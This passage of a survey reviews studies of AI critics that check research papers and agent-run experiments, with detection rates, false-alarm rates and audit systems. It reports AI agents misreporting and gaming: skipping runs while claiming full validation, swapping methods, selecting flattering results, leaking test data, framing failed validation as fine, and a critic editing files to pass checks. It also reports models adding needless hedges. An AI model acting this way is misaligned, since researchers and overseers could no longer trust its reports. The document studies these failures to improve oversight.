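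GPT-4o named the right kind of planted limitation in 52% of cases, compared with 86% for humans. A group of GPT-4o-mini agents that divided up the work reached 68%. Explaining the limitation was harder than naming its kind. GPT-4o's answers averaged 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 5 for how closely and specifically they matched the planted limitation, and humans' answers averaged 3.5.

To notice that something is missing, a critic must know what such a study would normally include. When GPT-4o could consult related papers, its success rate rose from 52% to 64%, and that of the group of agents rose from 68% to 78%. Human experts also rated the limitations that models named in real conference submissions. Without related papers, GPT-4o scored 3.5 out of 5 for importance but only 2.8 for soundness, so it tended to raise points that would matter if they were right. With related papers, its soundness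 score rose to 4.0. All the models in this study date from 2024, and a critic of new research would not know in advance which aspect to examine.

### When caution goes too far

An author agent can also respond to criticism by claiming too little. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to revise paragraphs from human-written papers so that they would hold up under peer review. Recent GPT models often added qualifications that nothing in the paragraph supported, and GPT-6-astra sometimes withdrew the original claims. In one paper, readability scores had confirmed that one set of summaries was simpler than another. GPT-6-astra, which saw only the paragraph, replaced this conclusion by saying that the degree of simplification was not established.

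Many of the decisions to back away from claims were justified. Two PhD students checked 58 claims against the full papers. Most were claims that GPT-6-astra appeared to have withdrawn. The students agreed that 20 of the claims it had changed were overstated or contradicted by the evidence, and judged all 20 changes warranted. The added qualifications were less useful. The students checked 60 of these from three models, and both considered 36 redundant and 16 warranted.

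Repeated review made the problem worse. When models reviewed a paragraph and then revised it, three GPT models withdrew 11–25% of the authors' claims after one round, compared with about 1% for Claude Opus 5.5. After three rounds, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length. A critic can reduce this risk by tying each proposed qualification to a specific gap in the evidence and saying which claims should stay as they are.

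AI reviewers may encourage unsupported qualifications. When Liao and colleagues removed only these from the revised paragraphs, two reviewer models lowered their soundness scores by an average of 1.1 points out of 10, though part of the drop may be due to other content lost in the cuts. Four PhD students, however, found GPT-6-astra's defensive versions harder to read than versions it had only polished, and thought the authors sounded less certain in them.

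## Which errors critics catch by reading a paper

To measure how well critics catch errors, researchers either plant errors in sound papers or collect papers whose authors have admitted a mistake. A model reads each paper and writes a review or a list of problems. A judge, usually another model, then checks whether the response mentions the known error.

Planting lets researchers choose the type and severity of each error. They can also have the model review an unaltered copy, which shows how often it raises false alarms. But planted errors may not resemble real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, had to replace a first set because models found the errors too easily. Clumsy wording can also make an error easy to spot. In *Beyond Imitation*, by Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), people read 50 planted contradictions and judged that 34% did not fit the sentences around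 them. Other planted errors hardly matter. For *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), a report on AI reviews at the AAAI conference, two people checked a sample and agreed that 22 errors belonged in a peer review and 9 were too minor to mention. Nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers, so a critic that catches 70% of planted errors may catch a much higher or lower share of real ones.

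Collections of real errors include only those that somebody noticed and the authors admitted, and they lean towards mathematics. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) used papers that authors had withdrawn from a preprint server, and 81% of its 245 test papers were in mathematics or physics. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 91 errors, only two of which concerned the set-up of an experiment. Both papers left out errors that a reader could not find in the manuscript, such as bugs in the code. A withdrawn paper may also contain errors that nobody has listed, so when a critic flags an unlisted error, it is hard to tell whether it is a false alarm.

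### 357 planted errors in thirty preprints

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed figures by error type in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They took 15 astrophysics preprints and 15 machine-learning preprints, all too recent to be in their models' training data. For each paper, they made one clean copy and three altered copies. Each altered copy had one error of each of four types, and across the three copies each type appeared once at a subtle, a clear and a blatant level. One astrophysics paper had too few equations to alter, which left 357 errors.

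- Citations: the paper misreports a source. A subtle error changed a cited figure from 14.3% to 16.5%, and a blatant one reversed what the source had concluded.
- Numbers: the paper's figures disagree. In one clear error, a 200-fold speed-up cut a 13-hour computation to 6 minutes, when it should have been 4. In a blatant one, the abstract mentioned 140 dwarf galaxies and the table listed 14.
- Mathematics: examples are a flipped sign, a product in place of a sum, and an equation whose units don't match.
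- General issues: the subtle ones are typos and broken links. The clear ones include references to evidence that appears nowhere in the paper, and the blatant ones include sweeping generalisations and abstracts that contradict the body.

Three models from different companies judged whether each review had caught each error. One of the researchers rechecked 132 of these judgments, all on one paper, without seeing what the models had decided, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the models had credited the review with a catch that the researcher would not have counted.

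In six of the twelve systems, a single model (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro) reviewed the papers with one of two prompts, either a one-sentence request for a referee report or detailed instructions of almost 6,000 words. Claude Code, a coding agent that ran on Opus 4.7 and could do calculations and download papers, was also tested with both prompts. Three more were publicly available reviewers. None of the systems had the code or data behind the studies, so they could use their tools only to check what a paper printed.

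The twelfth system, SKEPTHICAL, is the researchers' own. It divides the review among several models. Some read the whole paper for general issues. Others pick out important statements that rely on cited papers, download those papers and check the statements against them. Two models extract figures that ought to agree, and ordinary Python code does the arithmetic. Models also translate equations into a form that a computer algebra program can check.

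The table gives the percentage of planted errors that the main systems caught, with astrophysics first and machine learning second.

| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General issues | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 37 / 44 |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 60 / 64 |
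| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37 / 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| Claude Code, detailed | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| SKEPTHICAL | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |

The totals are uncertain by about 5 to 9 percentage points in either direction, and most figures for a single type by 10 or more. Newer models have replaced all three single models, so the best rates today may be higher.

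Zubeldia and colleagues did not plant errors such as missing controls or inadequate experiments, because judgments about these have no clear right answer. Their test therefore doesn't cover the untuned baseline or the single seed in the honesty experiment, and a system that scores 81% on it might still miss both.

### The model and its instructions

The choice of model mattered most. With the same one-sentence prompt, the share of errors GPT-5.5 caught was about 50 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's in both fields, mainly because GPT-5.5 caught more mathematical and numerical errors.

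Detailed instructions helped the weaker models most. They raised Gemini's total by 25 points in astrophysics and 40 in machine learning, and Opus 4.7's by 17 and 28. GPT-5.5 gained nothing measurable in astrophysics but 17 points in machine learning. Much of the benefit came from telling the model what to look for. A 471-word prompt that named the four types of error, with a short example of each, brought GPT-5.5 to 69% and 76% in the two fields. Those scores are statistically indistinguishable from those of SKEPTHICAL, which costs $2.41 and takes about 24 minutes per paper.

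The instructions also determined whether Claude Code used its tools. With the one-sentence prompt, it read each astrophysics paper and replied without running a calculation. It caught fewer errors than a single call to the same model. With the detailed prompt, it wrote and ran 21 longer Python scripts across those papers, and its detection rate rose by 32 percentage points in astrophysics and 39 in machine learning.

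More severe errors were not always easier to catch. Systems generally caught a larger share of blatant errors than subtle ones, but they caught clear general issues less often than subtle ones. Averaged over the systems that caught a meaningful number of errors, detection in machine learning was 71% for subtle general issues, 45% for clear ones and 81% for blatant ones. Detection in astrophysics also dipped for clear general issues. This is because typos are easier to spot than a method that doesn't match the results or a mention of checks that the paper never reports. Those last two are much closer to what a critic of experiments needs to find.

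### Retrieval and calculation

Most systems were worst at catching citation errors. In astrophysics, SKEPTHICAL caught 47% of them, and no other system caught more than 27%. SKEPTHICAL is required to download the cited papers, which explains much of its lead. Claude Code could have downloaded them too, but never did.

SKEPTHICAL had no lead in machine learning, where it caught 53% of the citation errors. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Claude Code caught 58–60% with detailed instructions and no retrieval, partly because more of the planted errors were detectable from general knowledge, such as a well-known method credited to the wrong paper. Claude classified 14 of the 45 machine-learning errors as detectable this way, against 4 of 45 in astrophysics. But the three models also did better than in astrophysics on errors that should have required checking the source. With the same mix of errors as in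 astrophysics, they would still have caught about 40% on average, compared with the 17% they actually caught there. The models seem to have learned the machine-learning literature better, so retrieval adds less.

In astrophysics papers, Claude Code caught 12 percentage points more of the numerical errors and 16 points more of the mathematical errors than a single call to Opus 4.7 with the same instructions. Neither difference was significant in machine learning papers, which had fewer equations.

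SKEPTHICAL's special checks contributed unevenly. In astrophysics, the numerical audit identified 27 of the 36 numerical errors that the system caught, but the mathematical audit identified only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors caught. Models reading the whole paper found most of the rest. When the citation and numerical audits missed an error, it was usually because they hadn't selected the altered statement for checking.

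### Small fine-tuned reviewers

Two of the public reviewers were small open models trained for the task. OpenReviewer-8B, trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, caught 1% of the errors in astrophysics and 2% in machine learning. PaperAudit-Bench's detector, built on a 14-billion-parameter model, caught 2% and 3%. Both did only slightly better in machine learning, the field they had been trained on, and they had the highest false-alarm rates of all the reviewers. The third public system, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, caught 41% in astrophysics, the only field in which it was tested.

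ProReviewer caught 27% of the planted errors in the test by Fang and colleagues, while fine-tuned reviewers of about the same size caught at most 5%, so small size doesn't fully explain their poor results. A model trained to imitate human reviews may pick up their tone and usual topics without learning to check anything, whereas ProReviewer has to check claims for its log.

### False alarms on the clean copies

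On the clean copies, every system in the main comparison except the two small reviewers had a false-alarm rate below 9% in astrophysics. In machine learning, most were below 10%, but the three single models with detailed instructions ranged from 11.5% to 22.7%. SKEPTHICAL's rates in the two fields were 2.8% and 4.0%. The short prompt that brought GPT-5.5 level with SKEPTHICAL on detection also gave it false-alarm rates of 17% and 21%.

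Flags about mathematical errors were the least reliable. For the frontier systems, 30% of these flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. Mathematical flags made up half of all false alarms. Models catch mathematical errors well, but an author who receives a mathematical flag on a sound paper has good reason to check it before changing anything.

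These rates probably make the systems look better than they are. Zubeldia and colleagues counted only definite objections, which excludes vague complaints such as "the baseline could be stronger", and they did not count ambiguous flags as false. The verdicts of the models that judged general issues often differed, and no person checked them. SKEPTHICAL's mathematics module decided which mathematical flags were correct for every system, including SKEPTHICAL itself, so a mistake in that module could make another system's valid flag look false.

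### Errors that undermine a paper's claims

Many of the errors above can be found by comparing two places in a paper. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tests errors that are harder to see. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were each given the same set of machine-learning papers. For each paper, the model listed the main claims, then altered passages so that one claim no longer held. The error had to be a conceptual flaw that fitted its surroundings and could be detected from the text. The researchers discarded errors that the model that planted them considered easy, or that it found when told the paper contained an error. They kept at most one error per paper from each model, which left 448 from Gemini and 265 from GPT-5, or 713 in total.

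GPT-5, the best of five models, included the altered passage among its ten most serious concerns in 39% of cases and ranked it first in only 9%. Newer models have superseded all five, so these rates don't describe current models. The rates were also low because the filter had deliberately removed obvious contradictions and trivial algebra mistakes.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each searched for errors they had planted themselves, after dropping the ones they rated as easy. They found 61% and 53% of the errors in algorithms and proofs, but only about a third of the incorrect or incomplete analyses. They found 33% and 39% of the implementation errors, such as an experiment that doesn't match the theory it is meant to test. These models are older and the labels are their own, but the gap suggests that skill at checking proofs doesn't carry over fully to checking experiments.

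Teo and colleagues measured how detection depends on an error's importance. They used a model to map the claims, evidence and methods of 257 AI papers as a network, then planted 1,164 contradictions at different distances from a main claim, each in a separate copy of a paper. Their review system, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, reads a paper three times before it writes a review. For more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, at least one of the system's four reviews caught the error, about four times the rate of the next best system. Part of this lead came from the model, since an older GPT-based review system improved considerably when the researchers switched it to Sonnet 4, though it stayed well behind. Sonnet 4 has since been superseded, but in every system detection fell with distance from a main claim. An abstract's main claim recurs throughout a paper, so a reviewer has many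 chances to notice a contradiction, while a detail of the training procedure may appear only once.

Reading a paper one passage at a time, while keeping a running summary of its definitions, assumptions and claims, can help a critic catch errors that span several sections. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted mathematical errors, false claims, faulty reasoning and experimental errors in papers from eight fields. OpenAIReview, which was built by a University of Chicago lab and not by OpenAI, reads in this way. With GPT-5.5, it caught 71.6% of the errors, compared with 59.8% when the same model read the paper in one pass. The gain was largest for errors in prose, such as faulty reasoning, where detection rose from 37% to 68%, and smaller for local changes to equations.

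### Missing information

Litvak is one of the few to plant errors by deleting text. Some of the 100 errors in the psychology papers were omissions, such as a missing explanation of how the researchers calculated their main measure. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors, the most of any system. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions.

In one of those seven, the altered paper no longer mentioned preregistration (filing a public plan before the study) or stated that it reported every measure and exclusion. Without these statements, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about this, but none of the systems did.

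GPT-5.5 also made about 51 comments per paper to find its seven planted errors. Litvak did not check whether the other comments were right, so precision is unknown. The judge was a model, and Litvak only spot-checked the planted errors and the judge's verdicts.

Systems often catch different errors, so combining them helps. Nguyen and colleagues raised detection from 71.6% to 83.3% by combining six models. But the false alarms add up too. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that lists ten problems each time it reads a paper, with a 10% chance of including a critical error among them. Someone may have to check about a hundred problems to find one such error.

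### Results on real errors

The early results on real errors were poor. Son and colleagues tested ten models on 83 papers with errors that the authors had acknowledged. The best model, OpenAI's o3, caught 21% of the errors, and only 6% of its flags matched a listed error. The 6% is a harsh estimate because any flag outside the list counted as false. With four attempts at each paper, o3 found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1, a weaker model overall, found 44% of the duplicated figures.

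Other older models also had trouble with figures. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two open models on 145 planted errors. The models caught fewer errors overall when given the figures as well as the text, and neither ever caught a reversed trend.

All these models are out of date, and later results on equations and proofs are much better. Jayaram and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 29 of the mathematical errors that Son's group had collected, and it caught 55% in a single pass. Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a paper into sections and spends more computation on the difficult ones, caught 90% with the same model. In one case, the single pass accepted a false claim about maps between mathematical spaces, while the tool constructed a counterexample. The improvement since 2025 is partly due to a more lenient judge, whose decisions a person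 checked. The tool also uses Google search in its last step, which can turn up a retraction notice. Zhang and Abernethy gave their models no web access for that reason.

Zhang and Abernethy let each model name up to five critical problems per paper. o3 again did best, identifying the authors' stated reason for withdrawal in 48% of papers when it read the PDF and 51% when it read the source text. An answer counted only if two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 itself, both accepted it. On the PDFs, o3 would have scored 80% with Gemini as the only judge and 50% with itself as the only judge. The two judges estimated that about 30% of the problems o3 named were real.

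The system that caught over 70% of planted contradictions in main claims did much worse on Zhang and Abernethy's withdrawn papers. Teo and colleagues report that it identified the exact reason for withdrawal in 16% of them, or 26% if similar concerns also counted. They suggest that their planted errors were easier to catch and that the system suits machine-learning papers better than mathematics papers. Its task was also harder than o3's, because it had to write a general review instead of listing critical errors. A system's score on planted contradictions therefore can't be used to predict how well it will do on real papers.

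Authors' reports give some idea of how critics perform on papers whose errors aren't already known. Google offered an earlier version of its tool to authors before two conference deadlines. Of the 733 who answered a survey after the machine-learning conference, 35% said the tool had found theoretical errors that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% said they had run new experiments because of it. Only 65% considered the feedback mostly or entirely factual. The authors who responded may not be typical, and the survey can't measure what the tool missed.

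### From most to least reliably caught

Percentages below without a named source are for the three strongest systems in the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues: SKEPTHICAL, GPT-5.5 and Claude Code, the last two with detailed instructions. Other studies supply the missing figures, but their rates aren't directly comparable, so neighbouring error types could be in the wrong order. The order mostly reflects how much information a critic needs beyond the sentence that contains the error.

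1. Numbers that disagree with each other (80–91%). Both numbers are in the paper, and simple arithmetic shows the conflict. Weaker models still miss many of these because they never compare the two.
2. Errors in equations and proofs (71–91%, and 55–90% of the real ones that Jayaram's group tested). The paper usually contains what the critic needs, but checking takes several steps. A slip in any of them can produce a false alarm.
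3. Contradictions and unsupported statements in the text (56–84%, including typos). Detection is best when the error affects a main claim. It drops when the critic has to connect a detail of the method with a result many pages later.
4. Faulty reasoning and analysis (68% for faulty reasoning in the best result from Nguyen and colleagues, about a third for flawed analyses in the older tests by Xi and colleagues). Each sentence can be plausible and consistent with the rest, so the critic has to work out whether the evidence supports the claim. Confounds and unfair baselines probably belong here, but too few studies have measured them separately to be sure.
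5. Misreported sources (18–60%). The paper alone can't reveal the error. The critic has to know the source already or retrieve it, and must first choose the right citation to check.
6. Missing information (no overall rate, but all seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test). No sentence is wrong, so the critic has to know what a complete report would contain and ask for it.

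## What critics find when they can run the code and read the logs

### Problems that leave no trace in the report

The critics tested on planted errors could at most recompute the numbers printed in a paper. Some problems show up only in the code, logs and saved results. An author agent can compute a metric on part of the test set, replace the method with a simpler one or discard the runs that went badly, and still write a report with correct arithmetic and modest wording.

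*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent's report credited a drop in error to one technique for estimating treatment effects, but the code implemented a different one. The code ran without trouble, so a critic that only checked whether it ran would have missed the substitution.

Discarded runs inflate a result the same way the ten checkpoints did in the honesty experiment. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites a case study in which agents trained many near-identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. Without the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

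A report can also attribute a real number to the wrong source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims from 18 agent-written papers against the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. Searching the files for each number accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers, so a critic has to find out which run produced the number. The researchers wrote a program that does this by comparing the words around each number with the possible sources. People could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, but they could also trace most of the numbers it did not certify, so failing this check is weak evidence of an error.

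Logs sometimes show an agent noticing a problem and then dismissing it. In one run from *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research questions, an agent noted that its scaled-down simulations did not reproduce a trend from the original paper. It later wrote that its validation was "actually OK — I just need to frame it correctly".

### Four hidden pitfalls

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for problems of this kind in two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist. They invented a task that the underlying models could not have seen in training, which was to classify sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. They then tested each system for four pitfalls:

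- Inappropriate benchmark selection means choosing test sets that flatter the method. The systems had to pick four of twenty datasets. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list, whatever their difficulty. The AI Scientist drew 18% of its choices from the easiest of five tiers, but 47% when it could see the best previous score on each dataset.
- Data leakage here means using test data in training. The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a perfect classifier should score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist exceeded the limit in five of twenty runs and reported 100% in three of them.
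- Metric misuse means reporting only the more flattering metric. The systems could choose between two equally valid metrics, one of which suffered more from the flipped labels. Neither system seemed to favour the higher score. But Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which metric the instructions listed first, and the AI Scientist often substituted metrics of its own.
- Post-hoc selection bias means using test results to decide what to report. The researchers took five candidate studies from each project and reversed the order of their test scores, leaving the training and validation scores unchanged. The AI Scientist had never picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores. Once that candidate had the best test score, the system picked it 49% of the time.

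The AI Scientist produced impossible scores in the leakage test by evaluating its classifiers on a subset of the data or on new data that it had generated itself. The researchers were looking for cases where it had looked at the test labels, which it had not done. Agent Laboratory also evaluated its classifiers in this way in two runs, and neither resulting paper mentioned it.

Luo and colleagues then measured how well a critic could detect the four pitfalls. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. The critic ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and was told which pitfall to look for. It judged each project once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well. In the table, false alarms are the share of projects without the pitfall that the critic flagged.

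| Pitfall | Detected from paper alone | False alarms from paper alone | Detected with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The critic was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is no better than guessing, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. The value of the logs is clearest for post-hoc selection, because a critic with the logs can compare the results in the paper with all the results the system obtained.

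Part of the gap follows from the design of the test. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own projects, so the researchers inserted them. To insert leakage, they changed the code and logs so that the training data included the test set, which left nothing to find for a critic that read only the paper. No critic ran the code, so the test doesn't measure what running it would add. A newer model would probably make better use of the logs, but it would have the same trouble if given only a paper that doesn't mention the problem.

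### Shrunken and swapped experiments

Agents also change experiments that they have difficulty running. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, examined 30 attempts by agents to reproduce published machine-learning work. Before each run, their auditing system recorded what the experiment required, such as its datasets, key components, baselines and metrics. Afterwards it compared the code and results with this record. Seventeen runs had at least one of five problems, and many had several:

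- Incomplete execution (16 runs): the agent stopped early but claimed to have validated everything. In one case, it ran one of three required configurations and skipped the comparison with the baselines.
- Silent changes to the protocol (6 runs): when a download failed, one agent trained a model from scratch instead of starting from the pretrained version, which made the comparison invalid.
- A replaced method (5 runs): when a text generator failed to compile, the agent substituted a lookup that searched for exact matches. This produced the expected metrics without any training.
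- A reversed conclusion (4 runs): the code was correct, but the experiment was too small for the method's advantage to appear. At small scale, for example, simple networks beat the more elaborate one that the original paper had favoured.
- Mislabelled output (2 runs): the numbers were right, but the agent saved them under non-standard names. This is a formatting fault and doesn't affect the science.

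The lookup would have passed any check that only compared numbers. Consistent with this, removing the numerical check from the auditing system lowered its average score for reproduction quality by only 0.7 points out of 100, while removing the check on whether the code and logs made sense for the experiment lowered it by 5.5. The counts above come from the system's own checks, so they may include false alarms. Yu and colleagues could also compare each run with an original paper, but a critic of new research has to use the author agent's plan instead, if the agent kept one.

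Shen and colleagues found similar problems when they audited 96 repositories produced by research agents. In 28 of them, the code did not match the report, most often because it implemented a substantially different algorithm or leaked test data. Rerunning the code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 repositories, including eight of the 28 mismatched ones, so a critic that only reran the code and compared numbers would have passed those eight. Their system, ReAgent, caught seven of the eight by comparing the report's claims with the code before running anything.

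Critics that read code tend to flag too much of it. Shen and colleagues adapted the critic from the hidden-pitfalls study and ran it with GPT-5.4 on the same repositories. It flagged all 28 mismatched repositories, but also 66 of the 68 sound ones. ReAgent's reading stage caught 23 of the 28 and wrongly flagged 16 of the 68. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a critic read short scientific programs eight times each without running any tests. It flagged 88% of the defective programs and 69% of the correct ones, in some cases because it judged one step of a program as if that step had to solve the whole problem.

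### MechEvalAgent, step by step

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built a critic that combines reading with running. MechEvalAgent reviews research in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Many projects in this field look for a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for one of the network's abilities. The review has five steps:

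1. Inputs: MechEvalAgent receives the plan, the report, the code and data, and a walkthrough of the code. If an agent did the research, it also receives the instructions that people gave the agent.
2. Coherence: it checks whether the conclusions match the recorded results and whether the code follows the plan. It also checks whether the effects are large enough to matter, whether the report justifies its main choices and gives some measure of uncertainty, and whether an author agent followed its instructions.
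3. Reproducibility: it runs the code block by block. A fresh agent then repeats the experiment from the plan and code without seeing the report, so that it can't copy the reported numbers. Another agent compares the new results with the original ones and allows a difference of up to 5%.
4. Generalisability: it tests whether the finding holds for a new model and for new data, and whether any new method works on a similar task. One successful example is enough to pass.
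5. Verdict: each item on the checklist passes or fails. MechEvalAgent carries out the whole review three times, and an item passes only if it passes every time.

Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 projects. In ten, an agent had replicated a known result, in ten, an agent had investigated an open question, and the other ten were repositories written by human researchers. Human judges using the same checklists found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these (77%) and reported 51 others that the judges had not.

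One of the additional problems was a correlation computed on only part of the data. An agent had studied how a model predicts acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent's replication gave 0.72 in all three reviews. The results differed because a line in the agent's code used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. A careful reader could have spotted that line, but the human judge did not, and the mismatch gave MechEvalAgent a reason to look for it. The full dataset gave a better result, so the agent had not picked the 20 examples to flatter its findings.

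In another project, an agent claimed that its results "strongly supported" a proposed circuit. The agent's own test showed that the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning it leaned slightly towards the wrong answer. This number was already in the agent's notebook, so a critic only needed to compare it with the conclusion. A critic can also find missing scripts by reading the repository. One human-written paper reported how well its method withstood attacks, but its repository contained no code for the attacks.

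Access to the code can also reveal that a criticism is wrong. A human judge criticised one agent for switching models without justification, but the code showed that the agent had switched only after the first model failed to load.

A human judge caught an error that MechEvalAgent missed in a project on how models handle instructions in several languages. The agent that ran the project reported that one neuron had an average effect of +0.13 across the whole task, but the figure came from translation alone. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this kind of misattributed number is common.

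The human judges were three of the paper's authors, with only one judging each project. They also rated MechEvalAgent's explanations, giving them more than 4.7 out of 5 on average. Nobody outside the team confirmed the 51 additional failures, and some of these may not be flaws in the research. The rule favours finding more problems, because one failure in three reviews is enough to count. The judges and MechEvalAgent also often disagreed about whether repeated code counts as redundant, which has little to do with whether a conclusion is sound.

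### What the comparison without execution measures

MechEvalAgent agreed with the human judges on more than 80% of checklist items. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when Bai and colleagues tested a version that saw only the final report and a version that could read the whole repository but not run it.

Agreement of 45% on pass-or-fail items is worse than tossing a coin, which suggests a consistent bias. Both restricted versions marked too many items as failed, especially those about replication and generalisation. The checklist asks whether the code runs and whether a second run gives the same results, so a critic that can't run anything has to guess or fail the item for lack of evidence.

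The drop therefore shows that a critic needs to run code to answer questions about execution, but not that a critic unable to run code would miss half the methodological flaws. The version that could read the repository did not attempt the coherence items, because the full version answers those without running code. The −4.2% result falls under coherence, so this comparison doesn't test whether a critic needs to run code to catch it.

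### Missing records and mistaken reruns

A critic can run only what the author agent has kept. Shen and colleagues started with 188 repositories and had to exclude 92, including 79 whose datasets or trained models were unavailable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, reports that 83% of the systems release their code but only 38% release random seeds and logs.

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every step, so separate audit agents can examine or rerun any of them. When the researchers inserted errors into claims, an audit agent identified them with an F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision, of 96.5%. Audit agents also found that the system itself had gained access to the test set while developing a model. The team located the round in which this happened, restored an earlier state, blocked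 the access and reran the affected research.

Even full logs may not show that an expected run is missing. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) recommends that agents also export a list of the runs they were supposed to carry out and a map of what each claim requires. In the honesty experiment, a plan for five seeds per method would have made the single seed stand out. But an agent that knows a critic will check the list may learn to write one that is easy to satisfy.

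*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) warns that an auditor's mistakes can make a correct result look false. In one case from Shen and colleagues, the coding agent Codex simplified an evaluation to save computation and concluded that it could not verify the reported improvement. ReAgent ran the official evaluation and got exactly the reported score. In another repository, ReAgent got a lower score than the report because a file that should have contained a trained model was a web page. It correctly recorded the check as blocked rather than as evidence that the author agent had misreported its result.

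Critics can also make the opposite mistake and confirm a result without reproducing it. The conference audit cites a benchmark in which agents sometimes returned the paper's own numbers when they lacked the materials to calculate new ones. In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited source files to justify a pass, against its instructions. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files and monitored them for changes.

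A second critic can catch some invalid reproductions. *ReproBridge* (2026) had people check 818 outcomes of attempts to reproduce results from eight papers, and they judged 39 invalid. As critics, Codex caught 31 of these and Claude caught 24. Each wrongly flagged four of the 779 valid outcomes, far fewer than the critics that search whole repositories for any mismatch.

### Does criticism require execution?

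Huang (2026), in *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, argues that serious criticism of published physics mostly comes from running calculations. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 worked through 111 published papers that used Quantum ESPRESSO, a program that calculates the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. For each paper, it wrote a summary and a plan, ran its own calculations within a few hours and compared the results with the published ones. Its results were within 5% of the published values for 76% of 571 numerical claims.

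The agent was told only to reproduce the papers' results, but it raised 88 substantive concerns about 47 of the papers (42%). It raised three while reading, 22 while working out why a calculation had failed, 49 when comparing a successful calculation with the paper, and 14 after a further cross-check. So 85 of the 88 (97%) came after a calculation. Not all of these concerns are necessarily errors in the papers.

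One concern was that the paper reported a gap of 571 millielectronvolts between two energy levels in tungsten disulfide, while the agent calculated 429. The agent's method matched the paper's value for a related material to within 2%, and experiments on tungsten disulfide give 400–410. Only a reader who already knew the experimental value could have told from the text that 571 was too high. By contrast, the agent needed no calculation to object to another paper, which reported a binding energy between a gas molecule and a surface that was at least a thousand times too large.

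The agent's reading summary contained no criticism, but this doesn't show that the agent could not have criticised the papers at that stage, or that critics have to run code to find serious problems. The agent's task was to reproduce results, and the summary was a plan for doing so, which gave it little reason to write down doubts.

The 97% also depends on how Huang determined when each concern arose. Huang used a keyword program and checked part of its output by hand. If a possible problem came up while the agent was reading and a calculation later confirmed it, the rule counted the concern as arising from the calculation. Other models classified the 88 concerns without access to the original labels. By their labels, the substance of 25 concerns was already in the reading summary, which lowers the share that came from calculations to 72%.

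All 111 papers had also been through peer review, which removes many of the errors that a reader can find. Huang acknowledges this and expects reading to uncover a larger share of the problems in unreviewed preprints. The same should apply to reports straight from an author agent.

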